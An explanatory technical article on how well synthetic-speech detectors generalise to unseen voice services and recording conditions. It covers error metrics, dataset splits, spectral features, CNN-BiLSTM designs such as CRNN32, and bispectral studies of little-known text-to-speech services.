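# How well synthetic-speech detectors work on unfamiliar voice services and recording conditions

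## What is a synthetic-speech detector, and when is a service "unseen"?

A synthetic-speech detector is a program that estimates whether a person or a machine produced the speech in a recording. Almost all current detectors are classifiers trained on thousands of labelled clips of human and machine-made speech, and they learn whatever differences happen to separate the two. Researchers build them mainly to protect voice-based login, such as in telephone banking, and to help check recordings in forensic work and the media. Much of the literature calls human recordings "bona fide" and machine-made ones "spoofed"; plainer terms are "genuine" and "synthetic".

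A training set covers a limited number of speech synthesis systems and recording conditions, but the recordings people want to check can come from anywhere. A detector that does very well on clips like its training clips may therefore do badly on others. How badly depends on how those clips differ from the training clips, and the published figures also depend on how the researchers set up the test.

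### From text or voice to waveform

A generator is any system that produces synthetic speech. Most generators perform either text-to-speech or voice conversion. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the usual steps of each. In text-to-speech, a front end turns written text into phonemes, the basic sounds of the language. An acoustic model then predicts an acoustic representation, commonly a mel spectrogram, which gives the energy in each frequency band over time. A vocoder converts that into a waveform, the series of amplitude values that a loudspeaker can play. Voice conversion starts from a recording of speech. The system extracts the words and pitch, combines them with a numerical description of the target speaker's voice, and computes a new acoustic representation, which a vocoder converts into a waveform.

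Newer systems do not always separate these stages. VITS, a text-to-speech model from 2021, combines the acoustic model and vocoder in one network, and VALL-E (2023) uses discrete tokens from an audio codec instead of a spectrogram.

Changing one stage is enough to make a different generator. *ASVspoof 2019* (Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues, 2019) describes two text-to-speech generators that are the same up to the mel spectrogram. One then uses WaveRNN, a neural vocoder, and the other uses the Griffin-Lim algorithm, which needs no training. A detector that has learned to detect traces of WaveRNN may find none in the second system's speech.

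A service is a speech generator that a company offers online. The customer sends text or a voice sample to a server and gets speech back. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), which tests a defence against voice cloning, describes how cloning works in products from ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax. The user uploads recordings, receives an identifier for the cloned voice, and can then request any sentence in that voice. The paper calls the underlying models black boxes. *ClearMask* (2025) also calls ElevenLabs and Play.ht "pure black boxes", because outsiders do not know their architecture or weights. A researcher who tests a detector on such a service usually cannot tell whether the service's vocoder resembles one in the detector's training data, or whether the company still runs the model it ran last month.

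A generator is "unseen" if none of its output was used to train or tune the detector, whether or not its design is familiar. Tuning counts because a developer who uses a service's clips to set a threshold or choose the best of several versions has fitted the detector to that service. The definition can be hard to apply to named services, because two of them may run the same open model, and a service that replaces its model becomes a new generator under the same name.

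### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detector gives each clip a numerical score. For the detectors studied in *Probing Speaker Identity Sensitivity in Audio Deepfake Detectors* (Dar and Ross, 2026), the score runs from 0 for genuine to 1 for synthetic; other systems use a different range or run in the opposite direction. Someone must then choose a threshold, and on this 0-to-1 scale every clip at or above it is classified as synthetic. A false alarm is a genuine clip classified as synthetic, and a miss is a synthetic clip classified as genuine. *FairSSD* (Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues, 2024) calls these errors false positives and false negatives, while *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) uses "miss" for rejected genuine speech and "false alarm" for accepted fakes.

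Suppose that a detector scores ten clips. The five genuine ones get 0.02, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.62, and the five synthetic ones get 0.25, 0.41, 0.48, 0.77 and 0.93. The errors then depend on the threshold:

| Threshold | False alarms | Misses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 80% |
| 0.35 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 80% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 5 (20%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 60% |
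| 0.70 | 0 of 5 (0%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 70% |

The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where both kinds of error occur at the same rate. Here that threshold is 0.35, and the EER is 20%. A lower EER is better. With real data, the two rates may not match exactly at any threshold, so researchers use the threshold where they are closest.

Accuracy, the share of all clips that the detector gets right, depends on the threshold and on the mix of clips. In the test part of ASVspoof 2019 LA, a standard dataset, just under 90% of the clips are synthetic, so a program that called every clip synthetic would be almost 90% accurate but useless. Accuracy and EER can also rank detectors differently. *SZU-AFS Antispoofing System for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024) reports two baseline detectors, one with an accuracy of 54.6% and an EER of 40.0%, the other with a higher accuracy, 67.8%,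 but a worse EER, 43.5%.

Scores that carry no information give an EER of about 50%. A higher figure may look impossible, but it has a simple meaning. Swap the labels in the example, so that the genuine clips have the scores from 0.25 to 0.93 and the synthetic ones those from 0.02 to 0.62. At 0.35 the detector now gets four out of five wrong in each class, and the EER is 80%. The scores still separate the classes, only the wrong way round: genuine clips tend to score as more synthetic than the synthetic ones do. Turning the scale upside down would bring the EER back to 20%, though one needs labelled clips to find out that it needs turning. This does occur in practice, with EERs of up to 91% in the tables of Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022), in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*

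The EER depends only on how the scores rank the clips. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, prove that any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the EER unchanged, because each threshold on the new scores divides the clips in the same way as some threshold on the old ones. That makes the EER convenient for comparing detectors whose scores run on different scales. But the threshold behind it can't be set in advance, because finding it requires the correct labels of the test clips. A detector with an EER of 11.2% on recordings from the internet rejected 78.7% of the genuine ones when Zhou and Wang kept the threshold that had suited its original test data. An EER is best read as a measure of how well a detector could separate two sets of clips given the right threshold, not as the error rate a user would experience, especially where fakes are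 rare.

### A new generator and new collection conditions

*A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (Huang, Mao and Qian, 2025) defines a synthetic clip by its generator and its source, which is the human recordings or text used to make it. A full description also needs the collection conditions, which include the microphone, the room, background noise, compression and any trimming of silence. A change in any of these three can make a detector fail, but a new generator affects a test differently from new collection conditions.

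A new generator changes only the synthetic clips, so at a fixed threshold any extra errors must be misses. New recording conditions can change both classes, since a telephone line compresses human and synthetic voices alike. False alarms can then rise even if every synthetic clip comes from a familiar generator. Dar and Ross report that AASIST, a small and widely used detector, had an EER of 0.83% on ASVspoof 2019 LA and 17.39% on its 2021 successor, whose clips had gone through telephone channels and codecs absent from the training data. The speakers differed too, so the channels and codecs may not account for the whole rise.

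Outside the laboratory, unfamiliar voice services and unfamiliar recording conditions tend to occur together. A clip from a new service often reaches listeners through a messaging app or video site that has compressed it again. If a detector misjudges the clip, only a test that holds one of these factors constant can show which one caused the mistake.

### Four ways to divide the data

Researchers always test a detector on clips it did not train on. How they divide the data determines what else is new about those clips.

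The simplest way to make a test set is to shuffle all the clips and set some aside at random. Staněk, Frič and colleagues (2026), in *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection*, did this with 82,283 English recordings from several public datasets, using 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing. No file appeared in more than one set, but they warn that the same speaker, source utterance or generator may have, because some of the datasets lack the labels needed to prevent it. A random split can show that a detector has done more than memorize individual files. It is almost useless for testing performance on unseen services, because any generator with more than a handful of clips will end up in the training set.

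A split by speaker keeps each person's voice on only one side, because a detector may learn to associate certain voices with one of the labels. Dar and Ross tried to measure this. They took 500 genuine clips per detector, half of which their index marked as sensitive to speaker identity, and used voice conversion to give each clip another person's voice. The sensitive clips' scores moved 19 times as much as the others' for AASIST and about 31 times as much for RawNet2. This fits their explanation but does not settle it, for two reasons. A converted clip is itself synthetic, so a detector ought to score it higher, and their index is built in a way that favours clips near the decision boundary, where scores move most easily. Splitting by speaker is still an easy precaution, but it does not by itself separate the generators or the collection conditions.

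To learn about unseen generators, one has to split by generator. ASVspoof 2019 LA is the best-known example. LA stands for "logical access", a scenario in which the synthetic speech enters the system directly, without a loudspeaker or a microphone in between. Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues built the dataset from the recordings of 107 speakers in VCTK, a corpus of English speech from a hemi-anechoic chamber, a room with almost no echo. The dataset has three parts, with no speaker in common:

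| Part | Speakers | Genuine clips | Synthetic clips | All clips | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 20 | 2,580 | 22,800 | 25,380 | 6 |
| Development | 20 | 2,548 | 22,296 | 24,844 | the same 6 |
| Test | 67 | 7,355 | 63,882 | 71,237 | 13, of which 11 unseen |

The other two generators in the test part use the same algorithms as two in the training part, though the organisers rebuilt them with recordings of the test speakers. Two of the unseen generators convert the output of a commercial text-to-speech system to the target's voice. So the dataset tests detectors on new generators and new speakers at once. Recording conditions hardly change, because every genuine clip comes from the same corpus and nobody added room or microphone effects. Müller and colleagues make this point, saying that the test part alone cannot establish whether a detector generalises.

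The organisers say that the 11 unseen generators may use techniques similar to the known ones, and one of them uses the same conversion model as a training generator but produces the waveform differently. *Attack Agnostic Dataset* (2022) deliberately varies the degree of novelty by dividing the generators among training, validation and test data in three ways. Some of these splits allow similar generators, such as two variants of the same vocoder, in both training and test data, while others keep generators similar to the test ones out of training as far as possible. An EER on "unseen generators" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which generators the detector was trained on.

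ASVspoof 5, the 2024 successor, also uses different speakers and generators across its three parts, with eight generation methods in training, eight in development and 16 in testing. Volunteers made its source recordings with many kinds of equipment, and the organisers applied codecs to both genuine and synthetic test clips. They also removed test speakers who appear in LibriSpeech, a public corpus, because a detector might already have learned from their voices during pretraining.

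The fourth way is to train on one corpus and test on another. This cross-corpus test usually changes speakers, generators and collection conditions together, which makes it closest to real use but makes a poor result hard to explain. The two corpora may also share source recordings. Staněk, Trnovská and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets*, examined 39 datasets and found that many take their genuine speech from the same few corpora, including VCTK and corpora built from LibriVox's volunteer audiobook recordings, such as LJSpeech. A detector that has learned the sound of VCTK can therefore have an advantage on other datasets that use it. The paper shows which datasets could overlap but not by how much, because few datasets document which speakers or files they took.

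In-the-Wild, which Müller and colleagues published in 2022, is the usual target for cross-corpus tests. It contains 37.9 hours of English speech by 58 politicians and other public figures, 17.2 hours of it fake. The researchers cut the fake clips from 219 video and audio files whose makers openly presented them as deepfakes, often with the speaker saying something absurd. They then looked for genuine recordings of the same people, such as podcasts and speeches, with similar background noise and manner of speaking. Zhou and Wang count 19,963 genuine and 11,816 fake clips; the average clip lasts 4.3 seconds.

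Fraunhofer AISEC, the German research institute behind the In-the-Wild dataset, offers it for evaluation, but some researchers also train on part of it. *Lightweight Resolution-Aware Audio Deepfake Detection via Cross-Scale Attention and Consistency Learning* (2026) splits it by speaker, so the test voices are new to the detector but come from the same collection as the training clips. The resulting EER is not comparable with that of a detector trained without In-the-Wild clips. The dataset also does not name the generators that made its fakes. These generators are probably new to a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 LA, but nobody can check this, and it is less likely for a detector with a large, recent training set. All of the fakes date from 2022 or earlier, so a service that opened later needs a separate test.

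## How do convolutional and bidirectional recurrent networks judge a recording?

The waveform of a four-second clip sampled 16,000 times a second is a list of 64,000 numbers. A detector with convolutional and recurrent layers usually converts this list into a picture of frequencies over time and runs small filters over the picture to find local patterns. A recurrent network then relates the early parts of the clip to the late ones, and a final layer produces the score. Most of these stages discard some information, which later stages cannot recover.

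### From waveform to spectrogram

A Fourier transform of the whole clip would show which frequencies it contains but not when they occur. The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) therefore cuts the clip into short overlapping windows and transforms each one separately. Rakhmatov, Abdirazakov and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of Synthetic Speech Using Spectral-Cepstral Features and BiLSTM Networks*, give the formula:

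```
X(l, k) = Σ x(lH + m) · w(m) · e^(−2πikm/n),   summed over m = 0 … n−1
```

Here x is the waveform, l is the window's index, H is the distance between the starts of neighbouring windows, and n is the number of samples in a window. The function w fades each window in and out. For each frequency k, the sum measures how closely the samples match a wave of that frequency. The sum is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the frequency and whose phase gives the wave's position within its cycle.

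*A Comparative Study on Recent Neural Spoofing Countermeasures for Synthetic Speech Detection* (Wang and Yamagishi, 2021) used 20-millisecond windows that started 10 milliseconds apart, with 257 frequencies per window. These settings turn the example clip into about 400 columns of 257 values. Longer windows separate frequencies better but locate them less precisely in time (RStudio, *Audio classification with Keras*, 2019). A 20-millisecond window can separate tones roughly 50 Hz apart, while a 100-millisecond window can separate tones 10 Hz apart but blurs together everything within a tenth of a second.

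A log spectrogram keeps the logarithm of the magnitude, so that faint components remain visible beside loud ones, and discards the phase. This may remove evidence of synthesis, because a vocoder that starts from a spectrogram has to construct the phase itself. *A Practical Guide to Logical Access Voice Presentation Attack Detection* (Wang and Yamagishi, 2022) describes phase-based features, such as group delay, as complements to magnitude-based ones.

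### Mel bands, the constant-Q transform and cepstral coefficients

A mel spectrogram groups the frequencies into overlapping bands that follow human hearing, which distinguishes low tones better than high ones. The usual formula converts a frequency f in hertz into mels:

```
m(f) = 2595 · log10(1 + f/700)
```

By this formula, the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz spans 2,840 mels. The lowest 1,000 Hz take up 1,000 mels and the highest 1,000 Hz only 138, so about 28 of 80 mel bands would cover the lowest 1,000 Hz and four would cover the highest. A mel spectrogram therefore keeps most of the detail that matters for understanding speech but loses much of the high-frequency detail.

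The constant-Q transform uses shorter windows at higher frequencies, so that every window lasts the same number of cycles, Q = 1/(2^(1/B) − 1), where B is the number of frequency steps per octave. One baseline detector in *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) uses 12 steps per octave, which makes Q about 16.8. Its window lasts 168 milliseconds at 100 Hz and 4.2 milliseconds at 4,000 Hz. The transform therefore has finer frequency resolution at low frequencies and finer time resolution at high ones.

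Cepstral coefficients compress each column further. For the best-known kind, mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), the calculation is:

```
MFCC = DCT( log( W · |FFT(frame · window)|² ) )
```

The FFT is a fast way to compute the Fourier transform, and the matrix W adds up the energy in each mel band. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites the log energies as a sum of cosine curves. The first coefficients describe the broad shape of the spectrum, which depends largely on the shape of the mouth and throat. Later coefficients describe finer ripples, and developers often drop them. Linear-frequency cepstral coefficients (LFCCs) use bands of equal width in hertz, so they preserve more of the high frequencies than MFCCs do. Constant-Q cepstral coefficients (CQCCs) start from the constant-Q transform.

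Each set of coefficients describes one moment, so developers often add first differences, which show how fast each coefficient is changing, and second differences, which show how fast that rate is changing. The simplest method subtracts the previous frame's value from the current one. Rakhmatov and colleagues instead fit a slope over two or three frames on either side. With two frames on each side and the window settings above, even the second differences span only about a tenth of a second.

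Rakhmatov and colleagues expect LFCCs to suit this task because they preserve high-frequency traces of synthesis. But the loss of high-frequency detail cannot be the mel scale's only weakness. When Müller and colleagues replaced mel spectrograms with constant-Q ones and changed nothing else, performance improved by 37% on average, even though the constant-Q transform also has few steps at high frequencies.

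Wang and Yamagishi trained one network six times on each of three inputs and tested it on ASVspoof 2019 LA. The EER was 1.9–3.1% with LFCCs, 2.4–4.4% with a spectrogram and 5.1–6.5% with the log energies of 60 equal-width bands. The log energies did worst even though they cover the high frequencies as evenly as the LFCCs do. The LFCCs came from only 20 bands but included the first and second differences, so the comparison does not show which of these choices helped.

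### Convolution and pooling

A convolutional layer slides small filters over the spectrogram. At each position, a 3×3 filter multiplies nine neighbouring values by nine learned weights, then adds up the products and one more learned number, the bias. For example, a filter with negative weights for the earlier columns and positive weights for the later ones gives a large output where a sound begins. A filter can detect its pattern anywhere in the spectrogram because its weights are the same at every position.

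Each filter produces a map of responses. The filters in the next layer combine all these maps, so they can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Between layers, the network applies a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Without this function, two successive convolutions would be equivalent to one larger convolution.

Max pooling shrinks each map by dividing it into blocks, often 2×2, and keeping only the largest value in each. This saves computation and makes later layers less sensitive to small shifts, but it discards where in the block that value was.

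Each output of a stack of convolutional layers depends on a fixed-length stretch of the clip, no matter how many layers there are. Wang and Yamagishi give this as a reason for adding a recurrent network, whose outputs can depend on every frame.

### How an LSTM carries information through a clip

A recurrent network processes a sequence step by step and passes a state from each step to the next. In simple versions, information from early steps tends to fade or grow out of control. Rakhmatov and colleagues illustrate this by repeatedly multiplying a number by a constant r. The number shrinks towards zero if r is below 1 and grows without limit if r is above 1.

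The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, reduces this problem with a second state, the cell. In the form now in general use, these equations describe one step:

```
Forget gate:     f(t) = σ( Wf·x(t) + Uf·h(t−1) + bf )
Input gate:      i(t) = σ( Wi·x(t) + Ui·h(t−1) + bi )
Output gate:     o(t) = σ( Wo·x(t) + Uo·h(t−1) + bo )
New content:     g(t) = tanh( Wg·x(t) + Ug·h(t−1) + bg )
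Cell:            c(t) = f(t) ⊙ c(t−1) + i(t) ⊙ g(t)
Output:          h(t) = o(t) ⊙ tanh( c(t) )
```

The vector x(t) is the input at step t, and h(t−1) is the output of the previous step. Training sets the weights W and U and the biases b. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to between −1 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors element by element.

The gates control how much of the old value the cell keeps and how much new input it adds. The cell carries its old value forward unchanged when the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, and loses it when the forget gate is 0. At settings in between, the old value shrinks with each step. If the forget gate stays at 0.9, 28% of a stored value remains after 12 steps, 7% after 25 and practically nothing after 400. This is one reason to shorten the sequence with convolutions first.

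A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, consists of two LSTMs with separate weights. One processes the sequence from beginning to end and the other from end to beginning. At each step the network places their outputs side by side:

```
h(t) = [ h_forward(t) ; h_backward(t) ]
```

If each direction produces 64 values for a given moment, the joined vector has 128. This vector depends on everything before and after that moment, so the detector needs the whole recording, or at least a whole segment, before it can give a score.

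### CRNN32, layer by layer

Singh, Singh and Nathwani (2021), in *Using Deep Learning Techniques and Inferential Speech Statistics for AI Synthesised Speech*, combined these parts in a small network, CRNN32, to distinguish human speech from the output of three little-known speech services. The "32" stands for three convolutional and two BiLSTM layers. This is the version that also identifies the service:

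| Layer | Output | Parameters | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 32×32×1 | 0 | |
| Normalisation | 32×32×1 | 3 | stored, not trained |
| Convolution, 32 filters | 30×30×32 | 320 | 32 × (3×3×1 + 1) |
| Convolution, 64 filters | 28×28×64 | 18,496 | 64 × (3×3×32 + 1) |
| Max pooling, then dropout | 14×14×64 | 0 | |
| Convolution, 1 filter | 12×12×1 | 577 | 3×3×64 + 1 |
| First BiLSTM | 12×128 | 39,424 | 2 × 4 × 64 × (12 + 64 + 1) |
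| Second BiLSTM | 12×128 | 98,816 | 2 × 4 × 64 × (128 + 64 + 1) |
| Flattening | 1,536 | 0 | |
| Dense, then dropout | 128 | 196,736 | 128 × (1,536 + 1) |
| Dense | 4 | 516 | 4 × (128 + 1) |
| **Total** | | **354,888** | |

The network first shrinks the spectrogram to 32×32 pixels and rescales the values using statistics from the training data. A 3×3 filter fits into 30 positions along a side of 32, so the first convolution produces 30×30 maps. It has 32 filters, each with nine weights and a bias, for a total of 320 parameters. The second convolution has 64 filters, each covering a 3×3 area on all 32 maps. Each filter therefore has 288 weights and a bias, for a total of 18,496 parameters.

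Pooling then halves each side to 14. Dropout, which has no parameters, sets randomly chosen values to zero during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one.

The third convolution has a single filter, which reduces 12,544 values (14×14×64) to a 12×12 grid. The BiLSTMs receive only these 144 numbers about the clip, as a sequence of 12 steps with 12 values each.

An LSTM with d inputs and u outputs has 4u(d + u + 1) parameters, because the three gates and the new content each need u×d weights for the input, u×u weights for the previous output and u biases. In CRNN32, u is 64. The first BiLSTM has 12 inputs, so it has 19,712 parameters in each direction and 39,424 in total. The second takes the first's 128 joined outputs as input, so it has 49,408 in each direction and 98,816 in total.

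Flattening puts the 12 vectors of 128 values into one list of 1,536. This list goes into a dense layer, where every output depends on every input. The layer contains 55% of the network's parameters. It has separate weights for each of the 12 steps, so the same pattern can count differently at the beginning and end of a clip.

The version that only separates human from synthetic speech has 354,630 parameters and two final outputs instead of four. The softmax function usually converts such outputs into scores that add up to 1. If the outputs are q₁ for "human" and q₂ for "synthetic", the synthetic score is e^q₂ / (e^q₁ + e^q₂). For example, outputs of 0.5 and 2.0 give a synthetic score of 0.82. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, commonly the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. In this example, the penalty would be 0.20 if the clip were synthetic and 1.70 if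 it were human. A score of 0.82 does not mean that 82% of clips with that score are synthetic, especially when the clips are unlike the training data.

### What remains in a 32×32 image

The resizing happens before any learned layer and removes much of the spectrogram's detail. Singh and colleagues cut their clips to between four and five seconds, so each of the 32 time steps represents 125 to 156 milliseconds. If the spectrogram reaches up to 8,000 Hz, each of the 32 frequency steps represents 250 Hz. Voiced speech has energy at multiples of the speaker's pitch, which is usually between about 100 and 250 Hz in adults, so most of these harmonics merge. Artefacts that last only a few milliseconds largely disappear.

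By default, the resizing layer in Keras, the software library behind CRNN32, computes each new pixel only from the nearest original ones. When it shrinks an image eightfold, it therefore skips most of the pixels instead of averaging them. If Singh and colleagues kept the default settings, a brief artefact could be kept or lost depending on where it fell in the image.

The first layers of CRNN32 closely match those in a tutorial on recognising ten spoken words from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Microsoft's *Build the model* starts the same way for a network that distinguishes "yes" from "no", and notes that the smaller image speeds up training but reduces resolution in frequency and time. The broad acoustic differences between words remain in the smaller image, but the traces that a good vocoder leaves may be lost.

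Resizing also limits what the BiLSTMs can detect. Each of their 12 time steps draws on 10 of the 32 time steps in the image. The first two convolutions together cover five, pooling adds one, and the third convolution adds four because its inputs are two image steps apart. Ten image steps last 1.25 to 1.6 seconds, and neighbouring BiLSTM steps begin about 0.25 to 0.3 seconds apart. The BiLSTMs can therefore compare pauses, phrasing and slow changes in loudness, but they cannot track individual speech sounds, many of which last less than a tenth of a second. Singh and colleagues chose BiLSTMs because they expected speech synthesis to create long-range dependencies over time. At this resolution, the BiLSTMs could detect such dependencies only if they extended over several tenths of a second.

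Even this assumes that the BiLSTMs run along the time axis. They step along the first axis of the image, which is time in TensorFlow's tutorial. But a spectrogram drawn in the usual way has frequency on its vertical axis, which image software normally stores first. The description of CRNN32 does not specify the orientation. If frequency came first, the BiLSTMs would step through frequencies, and the network would have no recurrent processing over time.

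A smaller input can help. Wang and Yamagishi had to add a layer that compressed the 257 frequencies of their spectrogram to 60 values. Without it, the network's EER ranged from 8% to 70% over six training runs. But they kept every 10-millisecond frame, and training could adjust the compression. CRNN32 labelled 98.1% of its own test clips correctly as human or synthetic, so fairly coarse differences must have been enough to separate those recordings, though these differences may not have come from the synthesis itself.

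### LCNN-LSTM, CRNNSpoof and a plain LSTM

Wang and Yamagishi's comparison of inputs used a network called LCNN-LSTM. It begins with a "light" convolutional network, whose characteristic operation is the max-feature-map. *Transforming acoustic characteristics to deceive playback spoofing countermeasures of speaker verification systems* (2018) describes this operation as splitting the feature maps into two groups, comparing them value by value and keeping the larger of each pair. This removes half of the values and in effect makes the filters compete at every position.

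The input is usually 60 LFCC values, including differences, for every 10 milliseconds. According to *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021), the convolutional part shortens the sequence by a factor of 16, to one step every 160 milliseconds, so the four-second clip has 25 steps. That is only about twice as many as in CRNN32, but here learned filters process the short frames before the sequence shrinks.

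Two BiLSTM layers follow, with a skip connection that adds their input to their output, so they only have to learn a correction to the input. The network then averages the result over all steps and computes the score from the average. It has about 290,000 parameters and accepts clips of any length.

Wang and Yamagishi compared it with a version that, like CRNN32, requires a fixed-length input and flattens the result. That version had more than 860,000 parameters, 710,000 of them in the layer after flattening, and its error rates with LFCCs were similar. Its input was long enough to hold 98% of the clips in full. When Müller and colleagues cut or repeated clips to fill four seconds, the average EER across their networks on ASVspoof 2019 LA rose from 9.9% to 18.9%. A fixed length seems to do little harm if it does not remove speech.

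*Recurrent Convolutional Structures for Audio Spoof and Video Deepfake Detection* (Chintha, Thai and colleagues, 2020) introduces CRNNSpoof, which applies one-dimensional convolutions directly to the waveform rather than to a spectrogram, followed by bidirectional recurrent layers. The network can therefore use phase and the finest timing, but it has to learn useful filters from the training clips alone.

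Müller and colleagues built a plain LSTM without convolutions as a baseline. It passes a spectrogram with 513 values per frame through three LSTM layers and a linear layer, then averages the output over time. It keeps the full sequence of frames, but it applies different weights to a pattern that moves to another frequency, whereas a convolutional filter would respond to the pattern in the same way.

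In that study, the EERs on whole clips from ASVspoof 2019 LA were 6.2% for LCNN-LSTM and 7.2% for the plain LSTM, both with constant-Q spectrograms, and 15.7% for CRNNSpoof. The plain LSTM's EER rose to 16.2% with mel spectrograms, so the choice of spectrogram affected its performance far more than the lack of convolutions did. CRNNSpoof gained no advantage from using the raw waveform, although other networks that use raw audio did better than all three.

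### Detectors built on pretrained speech models

These networks all start with random weights and learn about speech only from the detector's own training set. For CRNN32, that was about 6,000 clips, or roughly seven to eight hours of audio. A pretrained detector instead starts from a large model already trained on far more speech. A common choice is XLS-R, which Meta released in 2021 and trained on about 436,000 hours of unlabelled recordings in 128 languages, including audiobooks, parliamentary speeches and telephone calls. The version used in most detectors has about 300 million parameters, roughly 850 times as many as CRNN32.

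XLS-R takes the waveform as input. Convolutional layers produce one vector for every 20 milliseconds, and a transformer, a network in which each step can draw directly on every other step, refines these vectors. Pretraining is self-supervised, meaning it needs no human labels. It hides stretches of the sequence and trains the model to pick the correct missing piece from several candidates. The model has to learn a great deal about how speech usually continues, but this training doesn't indicate which recordings are synthetic.

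Training on labelled clips, such as those in ASVspoof 2019 LA, comes later. Developers attach a small classifier to XLS-R, often AASIST, which has about 300,000 parameters. AASIST treats frequency bands and stretches of time as points in a network and learns how strongly each should influence the others. In the combined detector, the vectors from XLS-R replace the features that AASIST would otherwise compute from the waveform. Developers can leave the weights of XLS-R unchanged or fine-tune them by continuing to train them together with the classifier.

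In their 2022 guide, Wang and Yamagishi report that a good pretrained wav2vec 2.0 model, the design XLS-R builds on, outperformed a strong LFCC-based detector on several test sets, with and without fine-tuning. They don't compare it directly with networks trained only on ASVspoof data, because the pretrained model also learned from outside recordings. Its lower error rate may therefore come as much from that extra data as from the architecture.

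## What have tests on little-known speech services measured?

Singh and Singh (2020), in *Detection of AI-Synthesized Speech Using Cepstral & Bispectral Statistics*, chose three publicly available but little-studied text-to-speech services: Natural Reader, Spik.AI and Replica AI. They argued that earlier detectors had mostly been tested on well-known synthesizers. A year later, they and Karan Nathwani collected more speech from the same services and trained the CRNN32 model on it. In both studies, the test clips came from the same services as the training clips, so the results show how well a detector recognises familiar services but not whether it would catch a new one.

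### Bispectral analysis

The 2020 study built on a method from AlBadawy, Lyu and Farid (2019), in *Detecting AI-Synthesized Speech Using Bispectral Analysis*. An ordinary spectrum gives the strength of each frequency but not whether different frequencies are linked. The bispectrum looks for such links by comparing three frequencies at a time:

```
B(ω₁, ω₂) = Y(ω₁) · Y(ω₂) · Y*(ω₁ + ω₂)
```

Y(ω) is the Fourier transform at frequency ω, and the star reverses the sign of its phase. The phase of the product is therefore the phase at ω₁ plus the phase at ω₂, minus the phase at their sum. AlBadawy and colleagues compute this product for many short segments and average the results. If the phases are unrelated, the products point in different directions and largely cancel out. If phases of 20° and 50° always occur with 70° at the sum frequency, and other pairs follow the same rule, the products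 point the same way and the average stays large. Dividing by the strength of the components gives the bicoherence, whose magnitude lies between 0 and 1:

```
Bc(ω₁, ω₂) = mean[ Y(ω₁)·Y(ω₂)·Y*(ω₁+ω₂) ] / √( mean[ |Y(ω₁)·Y(ω₂)|² ] · mean[ |Y(ω₁+ω₂)|² ] )
```

AlBadawy and colleagues described each clip by the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of its bicoherence magnitude and phase, eight numbers in all. They applied simple linear classifiers to 100 human clips from podcasts and 1,745 synthetic ones from Amazon, Apple, Lyrebird and public versions of Baidu's Deep Voice and Google's WaveNet. The area under the curve was 0.99, meaning a random synthetic clip would score as more synthetic than a random human one 99% of the time. But the test included only about 30 human clips, and all five synthesisers were in the training data.

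The researchers suspected that the links came from long-range connections inside the synthesis networks. To test this, they weakened WaveNet by setting one filter value to zero in one of its 24 convolutional layers. The bicoherence magnitude fell towards human levels, most when they changed the layer nearest the input, but the phase hardly changed. This is fairly good evidence that the generator affects the measurement, but it doesn't show that the generator explains the whole difference between podcasts and synthetic speech.

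A later test suggests that it does not. *Synthetic speech detection through short-term and long-term prediction traces* (Borrelli, Bestagini and colleagues, 2021) applied the same eight numbers to ASVspoof 2019 LA, where human and synthetic clips derive from one corpus. Accuracy was at best 73% on familiar generators and 59% on the test part, whose generators are mostly unseen; guessing would give about 50%. Even for a WaveNet-based generator in the training data, accuracy reached 62%. The comparison is not exact, because the clips and classifiers differed from those in the 2019 study, but much of the original 0.99 may have come from the contrast between podcasts and synthesizer output.

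### The two studies of Natural Reader, Spik.AI and Replica AI

Singh and Singh added six cepstral features to the eight bispectral ones: the mean and variance of the MFCCs and of their first and second differences. They took 110 of their 250 human clips from the data-sharing site Kaggle and recorded the other 140 themselves with a microphone. The 2021 study used human clips from Mozilla's data repository and from microphone recordings.

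| Source | Clips in 2020 | Clips in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 250 | 4,862 |
| Natural Reader | 79 | 3,172 |
| Spik.AI | 230 | 1,543 |
| Replica AI | 126 | 372 |
| **Sum** | **685** | **9,949** |
| **Total given in the paper** | **704** | **9,999** |

Neither sum matches the published total. For 2021, the results suggest an explanation. Several weak classifiers scored 49.33% on the 9,399 test clips. A program that called every clip synthetic would get the same score if 4,637 of the clips were synthetic, as the counts for the three services imply. The other 4,762 would then be human. Adding the 150 human training clips gives 4,912 human clips, 50 more than the paper lists.

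The main results were as follows:

| Detector | Training clips | Test clips | Human or synthetic | Human or which service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features, 2020 | 622 | 82 | 97.6% | 93.9% |
| Features, 2021 | 600 | 9,399 | 91.9% | 81.6% |
| CRNN32, 2021 | about 6,000 | about 2,000 | 98.1% | 96.9% |

The 97.6% accuracy from 2020 is based on 80 correct answers out of 82 test clips. With so few clips, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 99%. The 2021 feature models were trained on almost the same number of clips but did worse on a much larger and more varied test.

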